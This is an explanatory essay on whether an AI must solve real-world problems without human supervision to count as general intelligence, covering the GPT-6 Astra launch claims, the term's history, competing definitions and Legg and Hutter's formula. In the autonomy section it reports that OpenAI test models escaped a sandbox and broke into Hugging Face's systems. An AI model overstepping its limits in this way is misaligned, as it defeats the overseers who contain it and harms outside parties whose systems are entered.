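# Whether AI must solve real-world problems without human supervision to count as general intelligence

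## What general intelligence, autonomy and supervision mean here

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system with general intelligence, meaning competence across many different kinds of cognitive task. Humans are the standard example of general intelligence. A chess program lacks it, however well it plays. Researchers and companies have never agreed on what an AI system must do to qualify as AGI, and in September 2026 the disagreement came to focus on one system.

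On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a model that can operate ordinary software much as a person does. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026), in *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. He told the briefing that AGI was still a "gray, fuzzy thing", and when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, he called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this as an admission that AGI is now a marketing term.

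Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, congratulated OpenAI on X, writing "AGI has arrived." The post, reproduced in full in Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived'*, also said that OpenAI had trained Astra on about 100,000 Nvidia processors and that 400,000 more were on the way. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* pointed out that this was Huang's second such declaration of the year. In March he had cited the popularity of AI agents, systems that choose actions over time to reach a goal. On an earnings call in August he had called the milestone senseless and said that AGI had already arrived for certain tasks, which seems inconsistent with calling the intelligence general. Nvidia sells more chips if people believe Huang, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are a good reason to give their announcements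 little weight as testimony, though the announcements could still be true.

Others reached different conclusions about the same system. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that he was confident Astra would fail at some trivial things an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, told the magazine that nobody has a definition stable enough to judge Astra against. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry's claims, called the model impressive but expected "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks, though he labelled this verdict very tentative. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came years earlier. "We got AGI when we started to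 have language," he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

Some of this dispute is factual. Walsh's remark about eight-year-olds is a prediction that anyone with access to Astra can test. But Agüera y Arcas was talking about language models far weaker than Astra, so no discovery about Astra's abilities is likely to change his mind. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had been using Astra and told Musser that it only did faster what he could do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. Agüera y Arcas could accept all of this and still say that AGI is here, because he and Goertzel use different criteria. The AGI Society, an association of researchers in the field, complained in its reply, *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition, a test or a threshold. It also conceded that the field has no generally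 accepted test.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about how coming technologies might change war. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, meant machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain. They would be able to "acquire, manipulate and reason with general knowledge", and people could use them for almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. METR's *AGI*, a briefing by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes this definition beside several later ones. The definition already combines much of what is now debated: reasoning, learning (the machines "acquire" knowledge) and the ability to stand in for people at work. In 1997 there was little reason to distinguish these abilities, because humans had all of them and no machine came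 close.

Gubrud's use of the phrase did not catch on, and the people who later made it common came up with it separately. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, a 2011 blog post, Goertzel recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book, with the working title "Real AI", on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought the title too provocative because, as he explained in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), narrow AI is real AI too. Narrow AI means a program for one kind of task, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. Goertzel emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence".

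The editors also rejected "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Its natural opposite, "weak AI", would be an insulting name for Deep Blue. Worse, philosophers already used "strong AI" for a thesis about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The new term avoided that question and recalled the "g factor" in psychology, the general ability that IQ tests are meant to measure.

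The people who chose the word "general" used it to mean breadth. Goertzel admitted that it was not a perfect fit, since every real system is better at some kinds of problem than at others, and he treated generality and degree of intelligence as separate quantities. Musser illustrates the difference with pocket calculators, which are superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. Many people now use "AGI" for something that is both broad and better than any human, which the field's founders would have called superintelligence. Given this history, anyone who adds a requirement beyond breadth should have a reason, but the original meaning isn't binding, and a criterion that Goertzel and Legg didn't think of could still be a good one.

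### Conditions and evidence

People who argue about AGI often fail to distinguish what general intelligence requires from what would show that a system has it. Being able to steer, for example, is a necessary condition for being able to drive, because a person can't drive without it. It isn't a sufficient condition, meaning one that is enough by itself, because many people who can steer don't know how to merge onto a motorway. Having driven alone through city traffic every day for a year would be sufficient, or nearly so.

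Passing a driving test is evidence of driving ability, not the ability itself. The examiner watches for about half an hour and infers how the person drives the rest of the time. Some people pass on a quiet morning with an easy route and turn out to be bad drivers, while a farmer who has driven on private land for thirty years may drive very well without ever having taken the test.

That inference depends on how people learn. Someone who can park and change lanes in front of a driving examiner can usually also manage a junction they have never seen. A machine trained for months on the streets around the test centre might pass too, but its pass would be much weaker evidence that it could drive anywhere else. People have a similar worry about AI benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. Astra came close to a perfect score in one set-up of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark made of unfamiliar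 puzzle games, but the foundation that runs the benchmark declined to call Astra AGI. Johnson told Information Age that a high score shows strong performance on that benchmark but can't by itself put a system in a new category.

The distinction also determines what counts as an objection. One clear case of a generally intelligent being without X refutes the claim that X is necessary for general intelligence. Since humans are the standard example of such a being, a requirement that ordinary people fail is hard to defend. Refuting the claim that X is sufficient takes a case of something that has X and plainly isn't generally intelligent. Single cases do far less to weaken the claim that X is evidence of general intelligence. Driving tests would be worthless if people who can't drive passed about as often as people who can, but the farmer's case alone doesn't make them so.

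### The parts of supervision

In practice, supervision is whatever humans contribute to a task. Because they contribute different things at different points, "without human supervision" is not a single condition that a system either meets or fails.

One of the jobs OpenAI advertised for Astra, according to Fried, is filling out a draft tax return from a W-2, the form on which American employers report wages. Somebody has to choose the task by deciding that this return is worth doing now, and specify it by saying which year it covers and whether the taxpayer is filing alone or with a spouse. Somebody may help along the way, perhaps by finding a missing document or explaining a payment that doesn't fit any of the boxes. When the return is finished, somebody checks it against the records. If a figure is wrong, somebody corrects it or sends the return back. The word "draft" suggests that OpenAI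 expects the taxpayer to still do at least the checking.

A system can do without some of these contributions and depend completely on others. For example, a system that prepares tax returns might never ask for help but get one return in ten wrong. Someone would have to check every return, because nobody knows in advance which ones are wrong. The fact that a human supervised a system also doesn't show that the system needed supervision. An accountant who reads a thousand returns and finds no mistakes has supervised the work without changing any of it.

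It makes more sense to count only human contributions to the task at hand as supervision. If training a model counted, no AI system could ever work unsupervised, and neither could anyone who went to school. Harder to classify is the harness, the software around a model that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. It can greatly affect performance. The AGI Society reports that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests. A general-purpose harness is like better equipment, while a harness written for one particular problem, with half of the solution already in it, is closer to supervision.

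An AI system that works without human supervision may still be supervised by another AI. OpenAI said that other models played a significant role in supervising Astra's training, and one model can similarly check tax returns prepared by another. Whether the two models count as one unsupervised system depends on whether the checker is considered part of the system. The AGI Society makes the related point that abilities spread across several AI systems are not necessarily abilities of any one of them.

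### Autonomy

OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems", and Franzen (2026) repeated the phrase when covering the launch in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*. "Autonomous" here could refer to at least three properties, and a system can have any one without the others.

Autonomy could mean unsupervised problem solving, in which someone else sets the task and the system completes it without human help, checking or correction. For example, a taxi passenger chooses the destination and says where it is, and the driver does the rest.

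It could also mean goal initiation, where the system decides what to pursue without anyone asking. The taxi driver also does this, but mostly outside work. An agent does not necessarily initiate goals, because it can spend all its time on goals that other people give it.

Autonomy could also mean permitted autonomy, which is how much a system is allowed to do alone rather than how much it is able to. A driver who loses their licence over unpaid fines can still drive as well as before. Developers can even restrict an AI system because it has become more capable. Fried reports that Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity under its own safety rules. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to do more safety testing and limited the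 most powerful of these abilities to a small group of trusted testers. Judging Astra by what ordinary customers could get it to do would therefore have underestimated how much it was able to do alone.

A system can also do more than anyone has allowed. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for experiments, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform. This does not by itself show that the models initiated their own goals, since a system can break rules while doing a task that somebody gave it.

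### "Real-world"

Some people who say that AGI must solve "real-world" problems mean physical problems. The AGI Society's list of proposed tests includes the Wozniak Coffee Test, in which a machine has to go into a stranger's kitchen and make a cup of coffee. A system without a body would fail this test. METR instead defines AGI as AI that automates the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, so such a system could still qualify.

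Other people mean open-ended problems, where nobody has defined exactly what success is and relevant facts can come from anywhere. Marcus seems to use this meaning, since he contrasts open-ended tasks with "verifiable domains", such as mathematics, where people can check an answer against a clear standard. METR's definition drops the first meaning but keeps much of this second one, because it includes complex projects that last for months.

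The two readings can pick out different problems. A welding robot on an assembly line handles heavy objects all day, but engineers have specified nearly everything about its job. Working out why a company keeps losing its best staff involves no physical work, and half the difficulty is finding out what the problem is. Many tasks fall in between. In OpenAI's video demonstration, Astra booked a tennis court. It only operated software, but the booking determines who will use the court at a particular hour. ARC-AGI-3 is in between in another way. Its games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the goal. But designers chose each game's goal and the software can detect when it has been reached, whereas many problems at work and at home have no designer to set a goal.

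### The four proposed requirements

People most often add four kinds of requirement to broad competence. Some hold that a system must be able to solve real problems unsupervised, from the moment somebody sets the task to the finished result. Others require goal initiation, so a system that only does what people ask would not count, however well it does it. A third group requires that the system be able to do most of the work that people now do for pay. Others require that the system get better over time, either through continual learning, which means keeping and building on what it learns while in use, or by improving itself and the AI systems that come after it.

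## The view that broad cognitive ability is enough

Some people think a system is generally intelligent if it is good enough at enough kinds of cognitive task, even if it has no goals of its own, couldn't hold down a job and learns nothing from one day to the next. The philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen defended this view in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a 2026 commentary in *Nature*. They concluded that the best large language models (LLMs) already qualified.

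### The argument in Nature

They start by informally defining general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They say this takes both breadth, which is ability in many domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which is strong performance within those domains. They use clear cases to show how much of each a system needs. Humans have enough, but a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. They admit that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but they think people can recognise the clear cases without one.

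They then reject several requirements for general intelligence by comparing AI with humans. As Erika Johnson reports for their university, they argue that a generally intelligent system doesn't have to be perfect, because even experts make mistakes, or master every subject, because nobody does. It also doesn't have to work the way a human brain works or outdo humans, which would make it superintelligent. They answer the common complaint that LLMs "hallucinate", or state falsehoods confidently, by saying that people misremember things too, often just as confidently.

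The next step concerns evidence. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head to check that they understand something. People infer understanding from conversation and problem solving, and the authors say that the same should go for machines. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier takes basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test at the University of California San Diego in March 2025, judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans.
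- The expert tier takes gold-medal results at an olympiad, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier takes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models of February 2026 had reached the first two tiers. They don't require the third, because very few humans reach it. A standard that denied general intelligence to a model for not having revolutionised physics would also deny it to nearly everyone.

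The comparison with humans works well against people who demand perfection, but it can only rule out requirements that some humans fail. Healthy adults all pursue goals of their own, have bodies and learn from experience, so they can't show whether these traits are necessary for general intelligence or just happen to come with being human. Showing that the traits aren't necessary requires an example of something that lacks them and is still clearly generally intelligent. No uncontroversial example exists, so the argument relies mostly on imaginary ones.

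The comparison with human error is also too hasty. A commenter on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a discussion at the philosophy news site Daily Nous, argued that a philosophy professor can say roughly where their own knowledge runs out, while an LLM's mistakes are unpredictable. That contrast is probably overstated, but it matters for supervision, because someone who knows which answers are unreliable can limit their checking to those.

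### The oracle

Chen and colleagues concede that current models don't form independent goals, and that even coding agents usually start work only when a user sets them a task. They deny that this counts against the models' intelligence. They describe the Oracle of Delphi as a system that gives accurate answers when asked and otherwise does nothing. They argue that such an oracle would be intelligent, and that intelligence therefore doesn't require autonomy. They add that the two are easy to confuse because humans have both, and that autonomy matters for moral responsibility.

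Will Conner, replying at Daily Nous, thinks this is far too hasty. He finds it plausible that a generally intelligent system must be able to transfer knowledge across domains, form new goals in novel situations and pursue those goals adaptively. Anyone who believes this will deny that the oracle is generally intelligent, so the example assumes what it should prove. Conner thinks the two further remarks don't support the argument either. Intelligence and autonomy may well be different things, but intelligence could still require autonomy, just as fire requires oxygen.

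Conner is right that the oracle doesn't prove anything, but it still has some force as a counterexample. Counterexamples in philosophy always rest on a judgement about a case, and the judgement here is fairly strong. It would be odd to call an oracle narrow if it could, on request, design a bridge, settle a point of medieval law, explain why a marriage is failing and invent a good card game. Conner's proposal is reasonable, but Conner gives no argument for it that outweighs this judgement.

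A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) argued that a system that can handle open-ended situations must be able to generate and evaluate possible goals, because nobody has specified the task. Without this ability, the commenter said, the system only offers options, and the general intelligence belongs to whoever chooses among them. But the oracle could have this ability. Someone who has just inherited a failing farm could ask it what they should try to achieve, and to answer accurately it would have to compare possible goals, though it wouldn't pursue any of them unasked. The commenter gives a good reason to require judgement about goals, but a system could have that judgement without initiating any goals.

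The oracle is weaker evidence about unsupervised problem solving. Its answers are stipulated to be accurate, so nobody needs to check or correct them. It therefore can't be a counterexample to the claim that a generally intelligent system must get things right without a human watching. A better test would be an oracle that got one answer in ten wrong and gave no sign of which. I would not expect people to agree nearly as readily that this oracle was generally intelligent.

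### Bodies

The authors think people require a body only of AI. They argue that people would call an alien intelligent if it talked to them by radio, and would say the same of a brain in a vat. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and this didn't make him any less intelligent.

Hawking is a weak example because, as Conner points out, he was an embodied human being who acted on his own goals with technological help. The alien and the brain are better examples, but Conner suspects that people may agree these beings are intelligent without agreeing that they are *generally* intelligent.

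In the same discussion, Daniel Story found a problem with Chen and colleagues' definition of general intelligence, which is based on the cognitive tasks that humans can do. Humans do some of these tasks with their bodies, and Story counts motor control among them. The alien on the radio can't do those tasks, so under this definition it might be intelligent but not generally intelligent. It is also strange that Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric when their own definition refers to humans.

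This is an inconsistency, but it can be fixed. The definition requires a system to do *almost* all human cognitive tasks, so it could allow a few failures, or it could state that motor control isn't cognitive. Either way, it needs a principle for deciding which human tasks a system can be excused from, because otherwise a developer could excuse its model from whatever the model does badly.

Another argument for requiring a body is that some knowledge comes only from experience of the world. Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, wrote that LLMs decide legal cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have political or economic reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, so a model that learns only from the opinions never encounters those reasons. One commenter replied that this sounded like ignorance, not a lack of intelligence. That seems right, since an excellent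 lawyer from another country might make the same mistakes. Even if experience were the only way to acquire some abilities, it wouldn't have to be part of those abilities, just as most people need lessons to learn to read but don't need them in order to keep reading.

### The look-up table

The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that no list of things a system can do could define intelligence. He says a large enough look-up table could in principle handle every task that involves typing, but nobody would call the table intelligent.

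The example goes back to Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. The number of such conversations is finite, so programmers could in principle list every one in which one side responds sensibly. Whenever the other party types something, the machine finds a listed conversation that matches the exchange so far and types the next line. It would pass a Turing test of that length, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster because the programmers had done all the thinking.

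Nobody could build this machine. A keyboard with 100 characters allows 100¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰⁰, different conversations of 1,000 characters, which is less than a page. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but the sensible ones would still far outnumber the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

Maudlin replies that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example is about concepts. The example does show that good behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence by definition. But Maudlin also says that LLMs are proof that an unintelligent system with generally good outputs can be much smaller than the universe, which assumes that LLMs are unintelligent. Chen and colleagues deny this. Any system small enough to exist must produce most of its answers without having stored them, and the table example doesn't settle whether producing answers that way amounts to intelligence.

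Maudlin's point about evidence is a stronger objection to the argument in Nature. Shoppers can usually tell at a glance that fruit is real, but a glance would not be enough if they knew that many people had worked hard to make convincing fakes and that some might be on the shelves. Similarly, sensible conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a human because we know it comes from a normal human brain, but it is weaker evidence in a machine that engineers built to produce it. The stricter standard for machines that Chen and colleagues regard as bias can therefore be a reasonable response to what we know about the machines.

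The evidence about machines could become stronger, because researchers can look inside them. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, also replying at Daily Nous, mentioned studies in which researchers intervene on the internal activity of LLMs and find processing that resembles an algorithm. People don't normally get such a close look inside one another.

Requiring unsupervised success wouldn't rule out a lookup table like the one in Block's example. Programmers could in principle extend the table to cover actions, listing what to do next after every possible sequence of emails, camera images and error messages. The extended table could run a company for a year without human help and be no more intelligent than the original. So unsupervised success doesn't by definition guarantee general intelligence either.

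Success at real-world tasks without supervision is still strong evidence of general intelligence. A model that seems capable may be repeating answers from its training data. This is less likely over a long real-world task, because the possible courses of events multiply with every step and nobody has written down the right response to most of them. A new exam problem can provide some of the same evidence without any autonomy, but if the examiner helps, the answer doesn't show that the machine did the work by itself. Similarly, if a programmer rejects nine of a model's suggestions and accepts the tenth, the programmer deserves some of the credit for the result. Maudlin makes the same point about humans, whose answers are better evidence when they can't consult a phone.

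In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, the philosopher Edward Feser (2026) argues that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, combining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He thinks computers only simulate this, because they respond to the physical properties of symbols and not to their meanings. He compares this to stage magic, which can become more convincing without getting any closer to real magic. His objection applies to any performance, so none of the four added requirements would meet it. He would regard even a machine that chose its own goals and did every job as just a better simulation.

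Feser also objects that the definition in Nature is circular if a "cognitive" task just means one that requires intelligence. This objection is easier to answer, because researchers can specify which tasks count and how well a system has to do them.

### Performance and generality

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper from Google DeepMind, classifies systems on a grid of generality and performance. Above the lowest level, it measures performance against adults who have the relevant skill. For example, it would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are fluent in English.

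| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
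| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

A general system reaches a given level only if it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks. In 2023, ChatGPT was competent at short essays and simple code but not at most other tasks, so it counted as "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people mean by AGI.

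Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who dates AGI to the first language models, and Peter Norvig set a lower bar in their 2023 Noema essay, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They compared those models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was already general-purpose, though later machines far surpassed it. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality was crucial but replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct isn't yet good enough. Their reply makes one part of supervision, checking for errors, relevant to a definition that seems to be only about ability. An average accountant gets most tax returns right without anyone checking, so a system whose returns need much more checking performs below that level.

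Morris and colleagues base the grid on six principles. They look at what a system can do, not at how it does it or whether it is conscious, and they require performance as well as generality. They leave out physical tasks, although they accept that a system might need a body to learn some cognitive ones. They want tests to use tasks that people value in real life, and they prefer a series of levels to a single endpoint. They count a system as AGI if it can do the tasks, even if nobody deploys it, because laws and safety concerns can keep a capable system out of use. They rate autonomy on a separate scale.

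Potential can be hard to separate from human help. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as "expert" because its pictures were better than most people can draw. But they said it might be only "competent" in practice, because most users couldn't write the prompts that produced its best work. Skilled users sold such prompts to others. If a system needs a skilled user to do its best work, some of its measured potential may reflect that user's skill.

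The grid also requires abilities that concern a system's own thinking, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask a human for help. A system that never asked for help, even when it needed it, would therefore be less general, which is a good reason not to define AGI as AI that never turns to a human. Morris and colleagues didn't specify which tasks a system must pass. They expected the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since no one performs consistently well at everything.

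### Ten abilities

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) did specify the tasks in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. They score an AI on ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100% means AGI. They took these abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, which psychologists developed by studying which test scores tend to rise and fall together in humans. The paper's 33 authors include Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic.

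| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

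Many of the tasks are easy for people. In one memory test, the system must summarize the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. A retrieval test checks whether the system makes something up when asked for Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, which never happened. Chen and colleagues count impressive achievements across many fields, while Hendrycks and colleagues also deduct points for simple things that a system can't do. This helps to explain how GPT-5 could score only 57% a few months before Chen and colleagues declared that models of its generation were generally intelligent. Neither group requires autonomy, a body or a job.

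The score of zero for memory storage also matters for supervision. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that developers work around the limitation by giving a model a huge amount of text to process at once, but they say the workaround fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone then has to keep giving the system that context, which is a form of help. Hendrycks and colleagues still distinguish AGI from AI that could replace workers or do AI research by itself.

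As of August 2026, the definition's official page still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the published totals do not cover GPT-6 Astra. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) covers some later models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but it uses a separate set of 17 benchmarks, so its results are not directly comparable with the 27% and 57%.

That paper also re-scores the original profiles so that a good average can't hide a serious weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues worry about this too, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage. Multiplying the ten scores instead of adding them would be a strict solution, and would take GPT-5 from 57% to zero. But it would also give zero to a blind person, who can't do the visual tasks and is obviously generally intelligent. Even with addition, a blind person couldn't score more than 90%. So a score of 100% may be good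 evidence of general intelligence, but it can't be necessary for it.

A theory of human abilities also may not apply to machines. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) reports that, on a set of four benchmarks, a single underlying factor accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but 64% after the arrival of models that reason at length before answering. A strong score on one benchmark had become much less useful for predicting scores on the others. GPT-5's ten scores can still show how it did on the tasks tested, but predicting how it will do on other tasks needs separate evidence.

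### Which human?

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which humans are used for comparison. Morris and colleagues use the average skilled adult. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard for a perfect score, which they acknowledge requires mastery of all the abilities and not just a college degree. Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind paper, calls a system "minimal AGI" if it can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do, and "full AGI" if it covers the whole range of human cognition, including what only exceptional people achieve. A system could therefore be minimal AGI for years before it produced anything comparable to Einstein's best work.

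Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind with Legg, uses the higher standard. According to an October 2026 report in The Free Press Journal, he has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off date is useful because it prevents the system from memorising the answer. But almost every human would fail, so passing can't be necessary for general intelligence if ordinary humans have it. Passing isn't clearly sufficient either, since a system could be brilliant at physics and hopeless at most other things. It would also be little evidence of goal initiation, because the researchers would choose the problem.

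In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) doubt that general intelligence should be measured against humans. Apes presumably have general intelligence despite being bad at spelling, and people are bad at many things that other animals and machines do well. They understand general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many environments, and they see no non-arbitrary way to combine performance across these goals and environments into one score. They expect AI to be superhuman at some tasks while making mistakes on others that few people would make. If so, Toby Walsh could be right that Astra fails at things an eight-year-old can do, but this alone wouldn't show that Astra lacks general intelligence. By the same reasoning, an excellent IQ test score wouldn't show that Astra is generally intelligent.

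## The view that general intelligence must pursue goals on its own

Many definitions of intelligence mention goals. The best known in AI comes from Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, and Marcus Hutter, his doctoral supervisor. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collected definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, by which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition doesn't imply that a system must have goals of its own to be intelligent, so lacking them doesn't rule out the oracle that Chen and colleagues described. The mathematical version of the definition makes this easier to see.

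### The formula

In Legg and Hutter's framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent will eventually notice and change its guess.

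They define the agent's intelligence as its expected reward in every possible environment, weighted and added up:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions, observations and rewards.
- μ is an environment, a similar rule for what the agent observes and receives. The sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
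- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
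- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's overall score.

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter wanted agents to benefit, on average, from preferring simple explanations, so they gave simple environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) praises their attempt as conscientious but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

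Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter present it as a definition and suggest that a practical test could sample environments and estimate the weights. Still, the formula ranks some cases sensibly. Deep Blue gets a very low score because it only plays chess. A simple program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats the best one, scores higher because it has a little success in almost every environment.

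### What an oracle would score

A toy version of the formula shows how it treats a system that only answers questions. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. In the first two, the reward depends on answering questions correctly. In the third, nobody asks anything, and the system can earn a reward only by exploring and changing things.

| Environment | Weight | Oracle's reward | Weighted | All-round agent's reward | Weighted |
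|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions of one kind | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Questions of another kind | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| No questions | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.0875 |
| Total | | | 0.675 | | 0.6125 |

The oracle wins despite scoring nothing in the third environment. An oracle that could also act would score higher, but an agent can fail in any single environment and still get a high score by doing well in others.

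The result depends heavily on the weights. If the first and third environments swapped weights, the oracle would fall to 0.3375 and the agent would stay at 0.6125. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that an environment's complexity depends partly on which basic computer runs the programs, so changing the computer can change the ranking of two agents. They expect this to matter little for highly intelligent systems. However, anyone who doubts their use of Occam's razor need not accept the resulting weights.

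The toy case also favours the oracle, because the full formula covers infinitely many environments, and in many of them the agent's actions affect what happens next. Legg and Hutter think a measure of intelligence should include such environments. They criticise the C-Test, which asks for the next letter in sequences such as a, d, g, j, because the answers don't affect what comes afterwards. They write that success in the real world takes "more than an insightful spectator".

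An oracle, which only answers questions, would therefore probably lose many points. But the formula sets no minimum score for general intelligence, so it only supports the claim that an oracle is less intelligent than an agent that answers equally well and can also act. Legg and Hutter allow that something with no objective at all might be intelligent "in an abstract sense". They set this possibility aside because nobody could observe such intelligence and it would make no practical difference. Neither reason applies to an oracle, because anyone could check and use its answers.

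### Where the goals come from

In the formula, the agent doesn't choose its own goals. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but this would have limited the agent to one goal. Explaining the goal in words would have required the agent to understand language, which would have ruled out even clever animals. They settled on rewards, which work like treats in dog training. The dog always wants treats, and the trainer decides what it must do to get one, such as roll over or find a ball.

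An agent that ignored the rewards and pursued a brilliant project of its own would therefore get a low score. Under this definition, setting its own goals raises an agent's score only when doing so brings in more reward.

Legg and Hutter noticed that reward from outside the agent is a little odd as a model of humans, whose pain and pleasure arise inside them. They considered making reward part of the agent, but an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that judges the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they treated this system as part of the environment.

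### Demands for unsupervised work

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their 2026 reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite Legg and Hutter's definition as one of the original standards for AGI. They summarise those standards as robustness across environments, reliable generalisation to new situations and "autonomous goal-directed behavior", and they think Chen and colleagues have quietly lowered them. They say LLMs fall short because the models lack persistent goals, struggle with long chains of reasoning and rely on people to formulate their tasks, evaluate the results and correct the mistakes.

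Proponents of this view are right that Legg and Hutter's older definition involves goal-directed behaviour. The agent has to work towards a goal through its own actions, without help. But the goal comes from outside the agent, so the definition supports "autonomous" only in the sense of unsupervised problem solving.

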